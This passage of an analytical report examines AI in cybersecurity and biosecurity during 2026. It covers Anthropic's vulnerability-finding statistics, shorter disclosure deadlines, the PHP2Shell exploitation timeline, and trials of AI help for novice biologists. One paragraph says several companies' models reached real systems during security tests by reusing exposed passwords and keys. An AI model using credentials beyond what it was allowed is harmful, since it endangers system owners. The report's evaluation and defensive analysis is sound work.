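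The 629 on the dashboard counts reported flaws for which Anthropic knows that maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The 217 counts entries marked as fixed in a separate public ledger of individual findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) points out that the two describe different stages of the reporting process.

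| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 37,966 | Everything the models flagged, most of it unchecked |
| 7,349 | Entries in the ledger, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic withdrew |
| 5,087 | Flaws Anthropic has reported to maintainers |
| 629 | Reported flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched |
| 442 | Public vulnerability records (CVEs) that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic |
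| 217 | Ledger entries marked as fixed |

Anthropic does not explain why 629 and 217 differ. Delay probably explains part of the gap. Under the current policy, Anthropic waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes full details, and the ledger may not mark a flaw as fixed until then. But the ledger gained only 15 fixes between late August and early November. For delay to explain the whole gap, maintainers would have had to patch very little in the late summer and then release about 400 fixes in six or seven weeks.

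VulnCheck's own data suggest that 217 is too low. VulnCheck found 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities) for flaws attributable to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and a CVE usually appears once a fix exists. The 629 is therefore probably the better estimate. However, it counts all patches that came after a report, including any that maintainers would have written anyway, so it doesn't measure how many Anthropic caused. It also doesn't show whether users installed them.

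Only 12% of the reported flaws have a known patch. VulnCheck's repair rate of 0.6% is too low because it divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, and nobody has asked a maintainer to fix most of those candidates.

### Owners repaired their own code faster

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did much better. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150. CyberScoop reports that this was more than ten times the number Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. That comparison was not a controlled test, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Still, its 271 fixes exceed the 97 patches that Anthropic could count across 281 open-source projects in May.

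Companies fixing their own code were also fast. In three weeks, businesses patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview at this work, so the open-source projects evidently didn't need a stronger model to patch faster.

The largest figure is for Anthropic's own systems, where the company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. "Security issues" may be a broader category than flaws in code, so the 18,000 shouldn't be compared directly with the 629. Anthropic could also reassign staff to such work, and during an earlier push it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

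The published figures for these fast cases show that owners can fix a great many flaws quickly. None of the figures include how many known flaws the owner left open, so the share repaired could be anywhere from modest to nearly complete.

Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who owns the code. A company that finds a flaw in its own program can assign an engineer to fix it. An outsider has to find the right person, write a convincing report, keep the flaw secret and wait. The maintainer may disagree that the flaw matters, or may have to fix it without breaking other programs that depend on the code.

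Checking whether reported flaws are real also takes a lot of work. Anthropic sometimes hires firms to confirm a flaw, so that the maintainer gets a report that is probably right, but when it sends unchecked findings, the maintainer has to check them. A company that scans its own code employs both the people who run the scan and the engineers who deal with its false alarms, so it can slow the scanning if the engineers fall behind.

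Pay is also a factor in how quickly flaws are fixed. Firefox is open source, so open code alone can't explain the slow repairs elsewhere. Mozilla has paid staff, whereas many projects rely on volunteers who fix security flaws in their spare time. Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source software, says in *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings* that it has built its security programs to handle a general rise in discoveries. This is a vendor's account of its own readiness rather than a measured result, but few volunteers could make the same claim.

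At launch, Anthropic committed up to 25 times as much in model usage credits as in donations, based on the amounts in TechObserver's *Anthropic restricts new AI model after it finds thousands of software flaws*. Credits can help maintainers sort reports and draft patches, but unlike donations, they can't pay for the hours a maintainer spends deciding whether a patch is safe to release.

### Overloaded maintainers

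By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. Many were already flooded with poor bug reports written by AI. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says these reports have since improved greatly, as models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic test in early 2025 to more than 85% in 2026. Better reports may add to the pressure on maintainers, who can't responsibly ignore them.

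In that October post, Anthropic said it was still limited by the number of people who could validate findings. It responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a project the models' reports without a human check. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects that join don't have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but their maintainers have to review the reports themselves.

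Curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, shows how this can burden maintainers. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 reports that VulnCheck tallied, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

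VulnCheck argues that these results cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but both figures can be accurate because they measure different things. The 94.2% covers findings that a security firm had checked and, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it, includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The curl reports were sent unchecked, and Stenberg judged them by what matters to curl. His figure is closer to what a maintainer experiences, but one project is too few to give a general rate.

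Some maintainers also received more than one report of the same flaw. In early October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The November dashboard lists only 3,225. Anthropic says it stopped counting many reports because they duplicated its other findings, and some because it had withdrawn them. If the two figures cover the same reports, about a third of those sent were duplicates or were withdrawn.

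### What the critics dispute

In Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings. If an outsider already knew about a flaw, the entry belongs among the 419 withdrawn ones, which also include other kinds of retraction. So the jump from two duplicates to more than 1,600 doesn't confirm, as Garrity thinks it does, his September warning that the longer findings waited, the more likely someone else would find and fix them first.

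So the duplicates don't show that other people are finding the same flaws, but they do weaken the headline total. VulnCheck gives their share as 4.4% of all 37,966 findings. Anthropic marks duplicates in the ledger, where they make up 23% of the 7,349 findings. The unchecked candidates may contain many more.

In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the program "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched and said there was "something fishy about the data". His main objection was that Anthropic was asking people to trust totals they couldn't check. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A commenter replied that nobody could be confident of that without the data Schneier was complaining about.

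Anthropic defends the secrecy by saying that details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial remedy, it publishes a commitment hash for each finding in the ledger, which is a digital fingerprint computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can compute the fingerprint again and check that it matches, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the finding is real or serious, and about 30,000 candidates have no ledger entry. Schneier's objection is therefore still fair for most of the total and for nearly everything the partners found.

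VulnCheck knows of only two of the 442 CVEs it tracked that anyone has exploited. This is evidence against the most alarming accounts of the program, but it is weaker than it looks. The number could be low because the flaws were of little use to attackers or because defenders repaired them in time, and some attacks go unnoticed. Most importantly, the 442 flaws are already public and usually patched, so the sample leaves out most of the thousands of reported flaws that are still open.

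Anthropic did not respond to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment on VulnCheck's analysis, but it had already conceded part of the argument. Announcing a wider program of support for defenders in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It has also called the number of patches a more reliable, though slower, measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings. By that measure, the critics are mostly right about the results so far, though some of their calculations overstate the case.

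### From 90 days to 30

The slow repairs matter more if other people can find the same flaws. By convention, software companies and researchers have long kept a newly reported vulnerability private for about 90 days so that maintainers can fix it before attackers learn of it. Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it will shorten this period for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027.

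| Deadline | Until the end of 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Calling in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

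Anthropic gives two reasons. Models can now help write fixes, so repairs should take less time. And if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so it is less safe to assume that the flaw will stay secret for months.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance in any 30 days that somebody else will rediscover a given flaw. The chance over 90 days is then about 14%, and waiting quietly for a good patch is usually sensible. If the 30-day chance is 30%, the 90-day chance is about 66%, and staying silent mostly hides the flaw from users who could have protected themselves.

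Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth. In June, VulnCheck reported one public example, in which another security company, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. This rediscovery only wasted some of Anthropic's effort, because AISLE was also a defender. An attacker would have kept the flaw secret, so the known rediscoveries are probably more often harmless than rediscoveries overall.

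If people often rediscover the same flaws, the head start that Glasswing gave defenders would also shrink, because attackers with similar models could find some of the thousands of flaws still waiting for patches.

Publishing an unpatched flaw sooner lets users switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks, and it gives maintainers a stronger reason to hurry. But it also reveals the flaw to attackers who had not found it. A shorter disclosure deadline makes users safer only if it speeds up repairs, or if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway.

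Anthropic makes some allowance for this. It will agree on separate timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical standard. It also promises to include, where possible, a patch or another way to limit the damage, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. The new deadlines won't cover unreviewed findings such as those from OSS Scanner.

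Some serious flaws have already passed the old deadline without publication, and Anthropic is giving their maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the reports. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. A firm date may get the work done if the maintainers had simply put it off, but if they had nobody to do it, publication will reveal flaws that are still unfixed.

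## The PHP emergency of October 2026 and the problem of installing fixes

A patch protects only the people who install it. In October 2026, a very large number of people had to patch PHP at once, because the programming language runs an estimated 70% of websites.

Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to search PHP's code and found two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. The flaws let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in, then steal its data or change the website. A two-year-old bug had stumped human developers, but AI-assisted researchers turned it into working exploits in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, ranked the find among the most consequential security discoveries AI had made.

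### From discovery to attack

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 12 | The PHP project reserves catalog numbers (CVEs) for the two flaws |
| October 17 | Somebody tries to exploit them on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| October 21, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several further exploits, apparently from different attackers |
| October 21, about 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fixes |
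| By October 22 | The hosting company DreamHost has patched its entire network |
| October 24 | A researcher's decoy servers provide evidence of attacks that worked |
| October 25 | The security company Dream finds signs that attackers took over 25 real servers |
| October 26 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists both flaws as ones attackers are exploiting |
| October 28 | GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, records its first successful one |

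These dates come from GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) and from the statements collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) as the emergency unfolded. Decoy servers, often called honeypots, exist only to attract and record attacks.

PHP's developers meant to keep the details secret until the fixes were ready, but they got out early. Before the release, people on a public forum were discussing rumors that exploits had leaked. Krazit (2026) wrote in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the people who found the flaws "stumbled across the finish line".

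*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The dates fit that claim, since the first known attempt to exploit the flaws came five days after the PHP project reserved catalog numbers for them. But at least one attacker then had a four-day start on ordinary site owners, who had no fix to install until October 21. Amazon doesn't know how that attacker learned of the flaws. Tighter secrecy would have helped if somebody leaked them, but it would have done little if the attacker found them independently, perhaps with a similar model. Independent discovery would also make this a harmful example of the rediscovery that led Anthropic to shorten its disclosure deadlines.

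Many site owners acted before they knew whether the attacks worked. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that organizations around the world rushed to react, and Censys' *PHP2Shell* notes that government agencies across Europe took websites offline as a precaution. Some administrators tried temporary workarounds, but Gina Peter Banyard, one of PHP's core developers, warned that only an update would protect them. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the result as mass patching worldwide.

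### Who had a fix to install

How fast a website became safe depended on who ran its server. DreamHost's customers may have done nothing, because the company updated every machine for them. People who ran their own servers had to notice the warning, get the right package from their operating system's supplier and install it without breaking the site. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria pointed out that PHP also runs inside home routers, storage devices and business appliances. Their owners usually have to wait for the manufacturer to release a fix. Sanabria rated most of these devices a low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them.

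Some server owners had no official fix to install. The PHP project patched versions 8.2 to 8.5 but not 8.1 or anything older, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions. Their owners could move to a newer version, which sometimes means rewriting part of the website, look for a fix from another supplier, or take the site down.

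Counting the servers that remain exposed is difficult. Censys, which scans the public internet, updates its count hourly by reading the version number that each server reports. Some servers don't report one, and others have a fix that their operating system's supplier added without changing the version number, so they look vulnerable when they aren't. The scans also miss devices on companies' internal networks. The count is probably better for tracking how quickly servers are patched than for estimating how many machines an attacker could break into on a given day.

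The case also shows that the 100-flaw example overstated the repair share r, because it counted a flaw as closed once somebody had fixed it. For a given user, a flaw closes only if somebody writes a patch and the user installs it, so the share of flaws patched has to be multiplied by the share of patches installed. Suppose developers patch 95% of the flaws they learn about and a user installs 90% of those patches. Only 85.5% of the known flaws are then closed on that user's machine, less than the roughly 91% that defenders in the example needed to end up better off. For the two PHP flaws, the share was 100% for a DreamHost customer and zero for somebody still running PHP 8.1 without another supplier's fix. An average across all users would hide that difference, and attackers can search for users in the second group.

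### Why installing a fix is hard to automate

A month before the emergency, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the attacker's problems are all technical and the defender's are all political.

Martin (2026) also argues, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that an attacker's AI agent gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't. Automated tools are good at such work because they can keep trying until an exploit works. Defensive work often has no such signal. For example, an agent that changes a firewall rule can't easily tell whether it prevented an attack.

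Mistakes also do more damage when defenders make them. A failed attack usually has no further consequences, but defenders work on live systems that their organization depends on. A bad patch can cut off employees' remote access, and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from operating. Chismon remarks that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by their own security team. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down even if they have the same model as the attackers.

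The chair of the Financial Stability Board raised a similar worry in an August letter, warning that faster patching could itself cause operational problems if testing and recovery can't keep up (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). The Record reported that the NCSC has also warned of a "patch wave", in which new flaws emerge faster than most organizations can fix them.

Chismon's argument is convincing for installing fixes and responding to intruders on live systems, but weaker for earlier stages of defense. A developer can test a patch on a copy of the software, where a mistake harms nobody and the result is fairly clear, and the AI Cyber Challenge showed that AI systems can already do much of that work. Failure can also set attackers back. An attempt against a decoy server can reveal the exploit and the address it came from, which is a serious loss for an attacker relying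 on a flaw that nobody else knows about.

The PHP emergency fits Chismon's account fairly well. The owners who took their sites offline chose a certain outage over a possible break-in, and few organizations would leave that decision to software. Chismon suggests judging whether to automate an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those tests, an agent might reasonably install a minor PHP update on a small website that has a good backup. Moving an old payment system to a new version of PHP is much less predictable and harder to undo. He recommends starting with low-risk jobs such as summarizing threat reports. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a program meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks, but Chismon says the problem of making autonomous defense safe enough is still unsolved.

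Some organizations were slow to patch long before AI. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them trailing-edge organizations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. Spending little on security may have been sensible while attackers had better targets. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will make these organizations worth attacking by lowering the cost of each additional attack. To take a made-up example, no criminal would spend $1,000 worth of labor to steal $300 from a small firm, but many would if the labor cost $20. They also expect AI to shorten the time attackers need to write exploits, so slow organizations would have to patch faster than today's best defenders do.

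AI may also reduce the number of emergencies. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose 2025 analysis listed forty-four effects of AI on cyber conflict, also considered how AI could help defenders build safer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute and the NCSC make a similar case in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which covers uses such as strengthening systems before an attack and detecting threats. Software with fewer flaws needs fewer patches, so its users would avoid much of the problem Chismon describes. But the benefit is likely to reach new software first, and trailing-edge organizations run old software.

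### Why there were so few successful attacks

By late September 2026, successful attacks had not risen sharply, as they should have if AI favors attackers as much as the pessimists suggest. Martin noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. PHP2Shell looked like it could cause one, because the affected software was in use nearly everywhere and attackers had heard about the flaws early.

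By the morning of October 26, decoy servers and other sensors run by a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. That morning also had the busiest hour so far. By October 28, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts from only 414 addresses.

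These totals are a better measure of the attackers' persistence than of the danger. GreyNoise saw about four times as many attempts as Delft from about two thirds as many addresses, presumably because the two have different sensors and count differently. GreyNoise recorded an average of around 500 attempts per address.

Successes were rare. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35, all on decoys he had set up to favor the attacker. GreyNoise confirmed two, both from the same address, about 90 minutes apart. Apparently only some of GreyNoise's sensors were vulnerable, so dividing two by 209,276 would not give a meaningful success rate.

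The time from disclosure to attack depends on whether "attack" means an attempt or a success. The first attempts came four days before the fix. The first success came about three days after the fix on Karimi's favorable decoys, and six and a half days after it on GreyNoise's sensors. Headlines about exploitation before the patch were based on the early attempts, but Amazon said it was unclear whether any of those would have worked on a real system.

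There is less evidence from real victims, and it is less certain. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said on October 23 that an attack on a European government agency involved PHP2Shell, but withdrew the statement two days later. The most serious report is from the company Dream, which said that 25 servers had been compromised. It describes an apparently Chinese campaign that used AI, combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw and reached a system in an environment affiliated with the US government. If this single vendor's account is right, some attackers had a working exploit within four days of the patch.

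Four things could explain why so few attacks are known to have succeeded: attackers couldn't exploit the flaws reliably, defenders patched in time, observers missed the attacks, or the attacks haven't happened yet.

The first explanation has the best evidence. GreyNoise's vulnerable sensors were open to attack the whole time, so fast patching can't explain why attackers took a week to break into one. Sanabria found that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work, and said the world had been lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. Wiz, a cloud security company that Tsai quotes, also knew of no public exploit that worked against arbitrary targets. Steve Bagley explained in a video that the attack depends on conditions that are common on a test machine but rare on a busy real server.

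However, the security firms Trail of Bits and Calif reportedly built working exploits, which they kept private. Dan Guido, who runs Trail of Bits, called his company's exploit "production-grade" and said it worked on busy servers with ordinary settings. So a skilled team could do what most attackers apparently couldn't, and the known skilled teams in this case were on the defenders' side. Conversion was a problem for attackers too, even though they knew which software to attack and anyone could study the official fix. That weakens the usual claim that an attacker needs only one working exploit, because an exploit that works on a decoy may fail on nearly every real target.

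The attackers' delay probably helped defenders much more because servers were being patched in the meantime. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable servers receive the update every three days. If the first reliable exploit arrives after a week, about 20% are still exposed. If halving the number takes 30 days instead, about 85% are. The real figures for PHP servers surely differ a lot between large hosting companies and neglected websites, but each day attackers spent on broken exploits gave defenders more time to install the fix. Sanabria hoped the publicity had at least won security teams the support they needed to install it.

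A quiet outcome therefore doesn't prove that the industry overreacted. Irei asked in December whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. People who had to decide on October 21 didn't know that the public exploits would work poorly, and Trail of Bits' results suggest that a worse month was possible. Some of the closures may still have been unnecessary, but judging that would require comparing the cost of the downtime with the chance of a break-in at each site.

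Poor measurement explains part of the gap, though it's hard to say how much. On October 26 SC Media UK wrote that there were no known public reports of successful exploitation. Dream had found traces of the 25 compromised servers the day before, but the public didn't know that. Decoys mostly catch attackers who try every address they can find, and are much less likely to catch those who target one agency or company. Sanabria also cites research from the security company Root Evidence suggesting that published exploits are a poor guide to which exploits criminals have.

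Counts of attacks on new flaws may also fail to show AI's effect. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. If criminals' agents work the same way, AI could increase break-ins without a surge in attacks on new flaws. A company investigating a stolen password might never learn that an AI system had used it. In November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, its advice on defending against attacks built with AI agents.

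The remaining explanation is that the attacks are late. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo expected people to keep finding new ways to exploit the PHP flaws for many months, and old routers and abandoned websites give attackers plenty of time. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and said that "tech on the cheap" had left organizations exposed. Such forecasts are hard to assess because a quiet year could mean either that a wave of attacks is delayed or that none is coming.

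The PHP flaws allow a narrower test. If a reliable exploit becomes public, attackers will no longer have to write their own to break into unpatched servers. A sharp rise in break-ins would then mean that attackers' limited skill had been protecting those servers. If break-ins stayed rare, the more likely reason would be that the websites worth attacking had already installed the fix.

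## Biology: a laboratory trial of novices, and the time a vaccine takes

In the PHP emergency, attackers and defenders did nearly all their work on computers. In biology, someone eventually has to handle living material, and a person can know how to do that without being able to do it. This slows down both people who want to cause harm and people who want to make a vaccine.

Both groups draw on much of the same knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. The shared-skill link therefore mostly holds in biology, and whether the symmetry assumption holds depends on the other three links: uplift, conversion and access.

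### 153 novices in a laboratory

In June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI expected some of its upcoming models to be capable of "novice uplift", meaning they could help people with little or no scientific training create biological weapons. Late that month, Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, began a trial to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial with 153 people recruited from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the practical skills that worry biosecurity researchers. Staff gave them safety training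 and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

An independent statistician assigned participants at random, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check the draw. Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well their safeguards worked.

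Participants knew whether they had AI, since no placebo exists for a chatbot, but the people who judged their work did not. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the assessors received them in batches that mixed both groups. The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of three core tasks, before the work began.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
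|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells growing, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Completion rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completion rate that outside forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |

The difference in the first row means very little. One more success in the AI group would have raised its completion rate to 6.5% and erased the gap. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting completion by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about two and a half.

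AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a routine skill in medical research. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among the 128 who attended regularly. The AI group as a whole also succeeded about six days sooner.

### What a null result on older models can support

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates than they got, so their trial was too small. They calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. AI may therefore have made a difference even though the trial found no significant one.

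Only four of the 77 people in the AI group finished. That is hard to reconcile with a true rate much above 13%, so the forecasters' 27% was almost certainly too high for these people, tasks and models. It is fairly certain that few novices with mid-2025 models would have finished, but quite uncertain whether the models made finishing somewhat more likely.

To better estimate the relative effect, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. But it agrees with the data on intermediate steps. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step.

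A bottleneck could explain why people got further without finishing more often. Suppose a job has three parts, and a novice has a 70% chance of managing each of the first two and a 13% chance of managing the third. About 6% of novices would finish. If AI guaranteed success on the first two parts but didn't help with the third, only 13% would finish.

It is harder to judge how far these numbers apply outside the trial, because the trial was easier than real misuse in some ways and more restrictive in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and some tasks were easier than their real counterparts. A novice working alone outside the trial would presumably do worse. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, find an experienced partner, or learn to use the models better than a four-hour course allows.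 Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

GPT-5 became available to participants only in August 2025, partway through the trial, and is now several generations old. The trial's null result therefore does not set an upper limit on how much a 2026 model can help a novice. It does show that a model's high test scores alone are poor evidence of what an untrained person will achieve with it.

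### Answering questions and working by hand

A second study from the same month found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%.

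On three of the four question sets that experts also answered, the novices with AI did better than the experts. However, the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so some novices evidently ignored good answers or failed to get them from the models.

The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten participants alternated between working with AI and without it, while the other 47 each worked in one condition, usually on a single task. Participants knew which condition they were in, some had experience testing language models, and a few found published questions online. These flaws alone probably don't explain an effect this large, but they could have changed its size.

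Zhang, Knight and colleagues also emphasize that 89.6% of AI users gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of these users may have had difficulty without mentioning it. Many of the problems they were given were also ordinary biology test questions, which a well-designed safeguard might reasonably let through.

AI probably helped so much in one study and so little in the other because the tasks were different. Model quality can't explain the gap, because both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

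Whoever writes a test question has already identified the problem and included most of the necessary details. In a laboratory, a novice must first notice that something has gone wrong, then describe it well enough for a model to help. Novices also can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. On one of Active Site's tasks, which required choosing exact materials, the models frequently gave wrong answers. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct about as often.

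Some of what the novices needed to learn was hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows what competent work looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

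One result from the computer study supports a narrower explanation, that AI saves novices much of the work of finding information. On one of the long tasks, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, and the AI group's advantage disappeared. It scored 0.53, and the internet group scored 0.58. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that having the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. The result isn't conclusive, because the task was also affected by missing instructions and by the models refusing some requests.

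### What developers report about newer models

In their 2026 system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards, developers express more concern about biology than the Active Site trial alone would justify. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, could significantly help well-resourced threat actors if it had no safeguards. It considered the help from the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 limited, with some uncertainty.

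The later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need for a new weapon. Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the first threshold, so it applies the safeguards as if it did. It concludes that the model does not cross the second.

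Treating a threshold as crossed is a precaution, but people often misread it as a finding. The expert biologists who reviewed Mythos 5.1 were less impressed than the precaution might imply. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave it a median of 2 for uplift, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model no higher.

The reviewers also found order-of-magnitude errors, figures that turned out to be guesses, and plans that stayed optimistic until somebody challenged them. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. Hong and colleagues suspected the same problem among their novices, who used AI released about a year earlier. This suggests that trained people gain more from such models than untrained people do, and the great majority of trained biologists are not attackers.

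Some evidence points to larger gains since 2025. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without the model to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Those scores presumably rate plans rather than physical work, so they can't be compared with Active Site's completion rates.

No newer public trial has repeated the laboratory test, partly because developers now have little need of it for their own decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that Anthropic already assumes its strongest models can help people with basic training, so its assessment focuses on whether they can replace experts. MCNAIR wants more tests with human participants and more tests run independently. For now, the best public evidence on novices in the laboratory is a trial of models from mid-2025.

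Anthropic restricts the most sensitive biology abilities of its strongest models to approved users, and some developers leave hazardous material out of their training data. Specialized biological design tools are much more open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. Researchers use many of these tools to design treatments, so restricting them would hinder that work. Nobody has established how much the tools help people who lack the training to test a design.

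### From a design to protected people

For protectors, a good design is the start of a long process. Scientists have to make the product and test it in the laboratory, usually in animals too, and then in larger and larger groups of people. A regulator has to approve it, factories have to produce it, and someone has to deliver it to the people who need it.

AI already helps with the first step. Hong and colleagues contrast the novices in their trial with trained researchers who have worked successfully with AI "co-scientists". In 2025, for example, a team led by Stanford researchers used AI agents to design 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes COVID-19. In laboratory tests, two showed improved binding to recent variants. Binding is an early sign that a molecule might work, but the team had no evidence that either nanobody protected an animal or a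 person.

That ratio of designs to promising results is fairly typical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI-generated protein designs often fail and need physical testing. They still speed up research, because testing them takes much less time than devising each design by hand.

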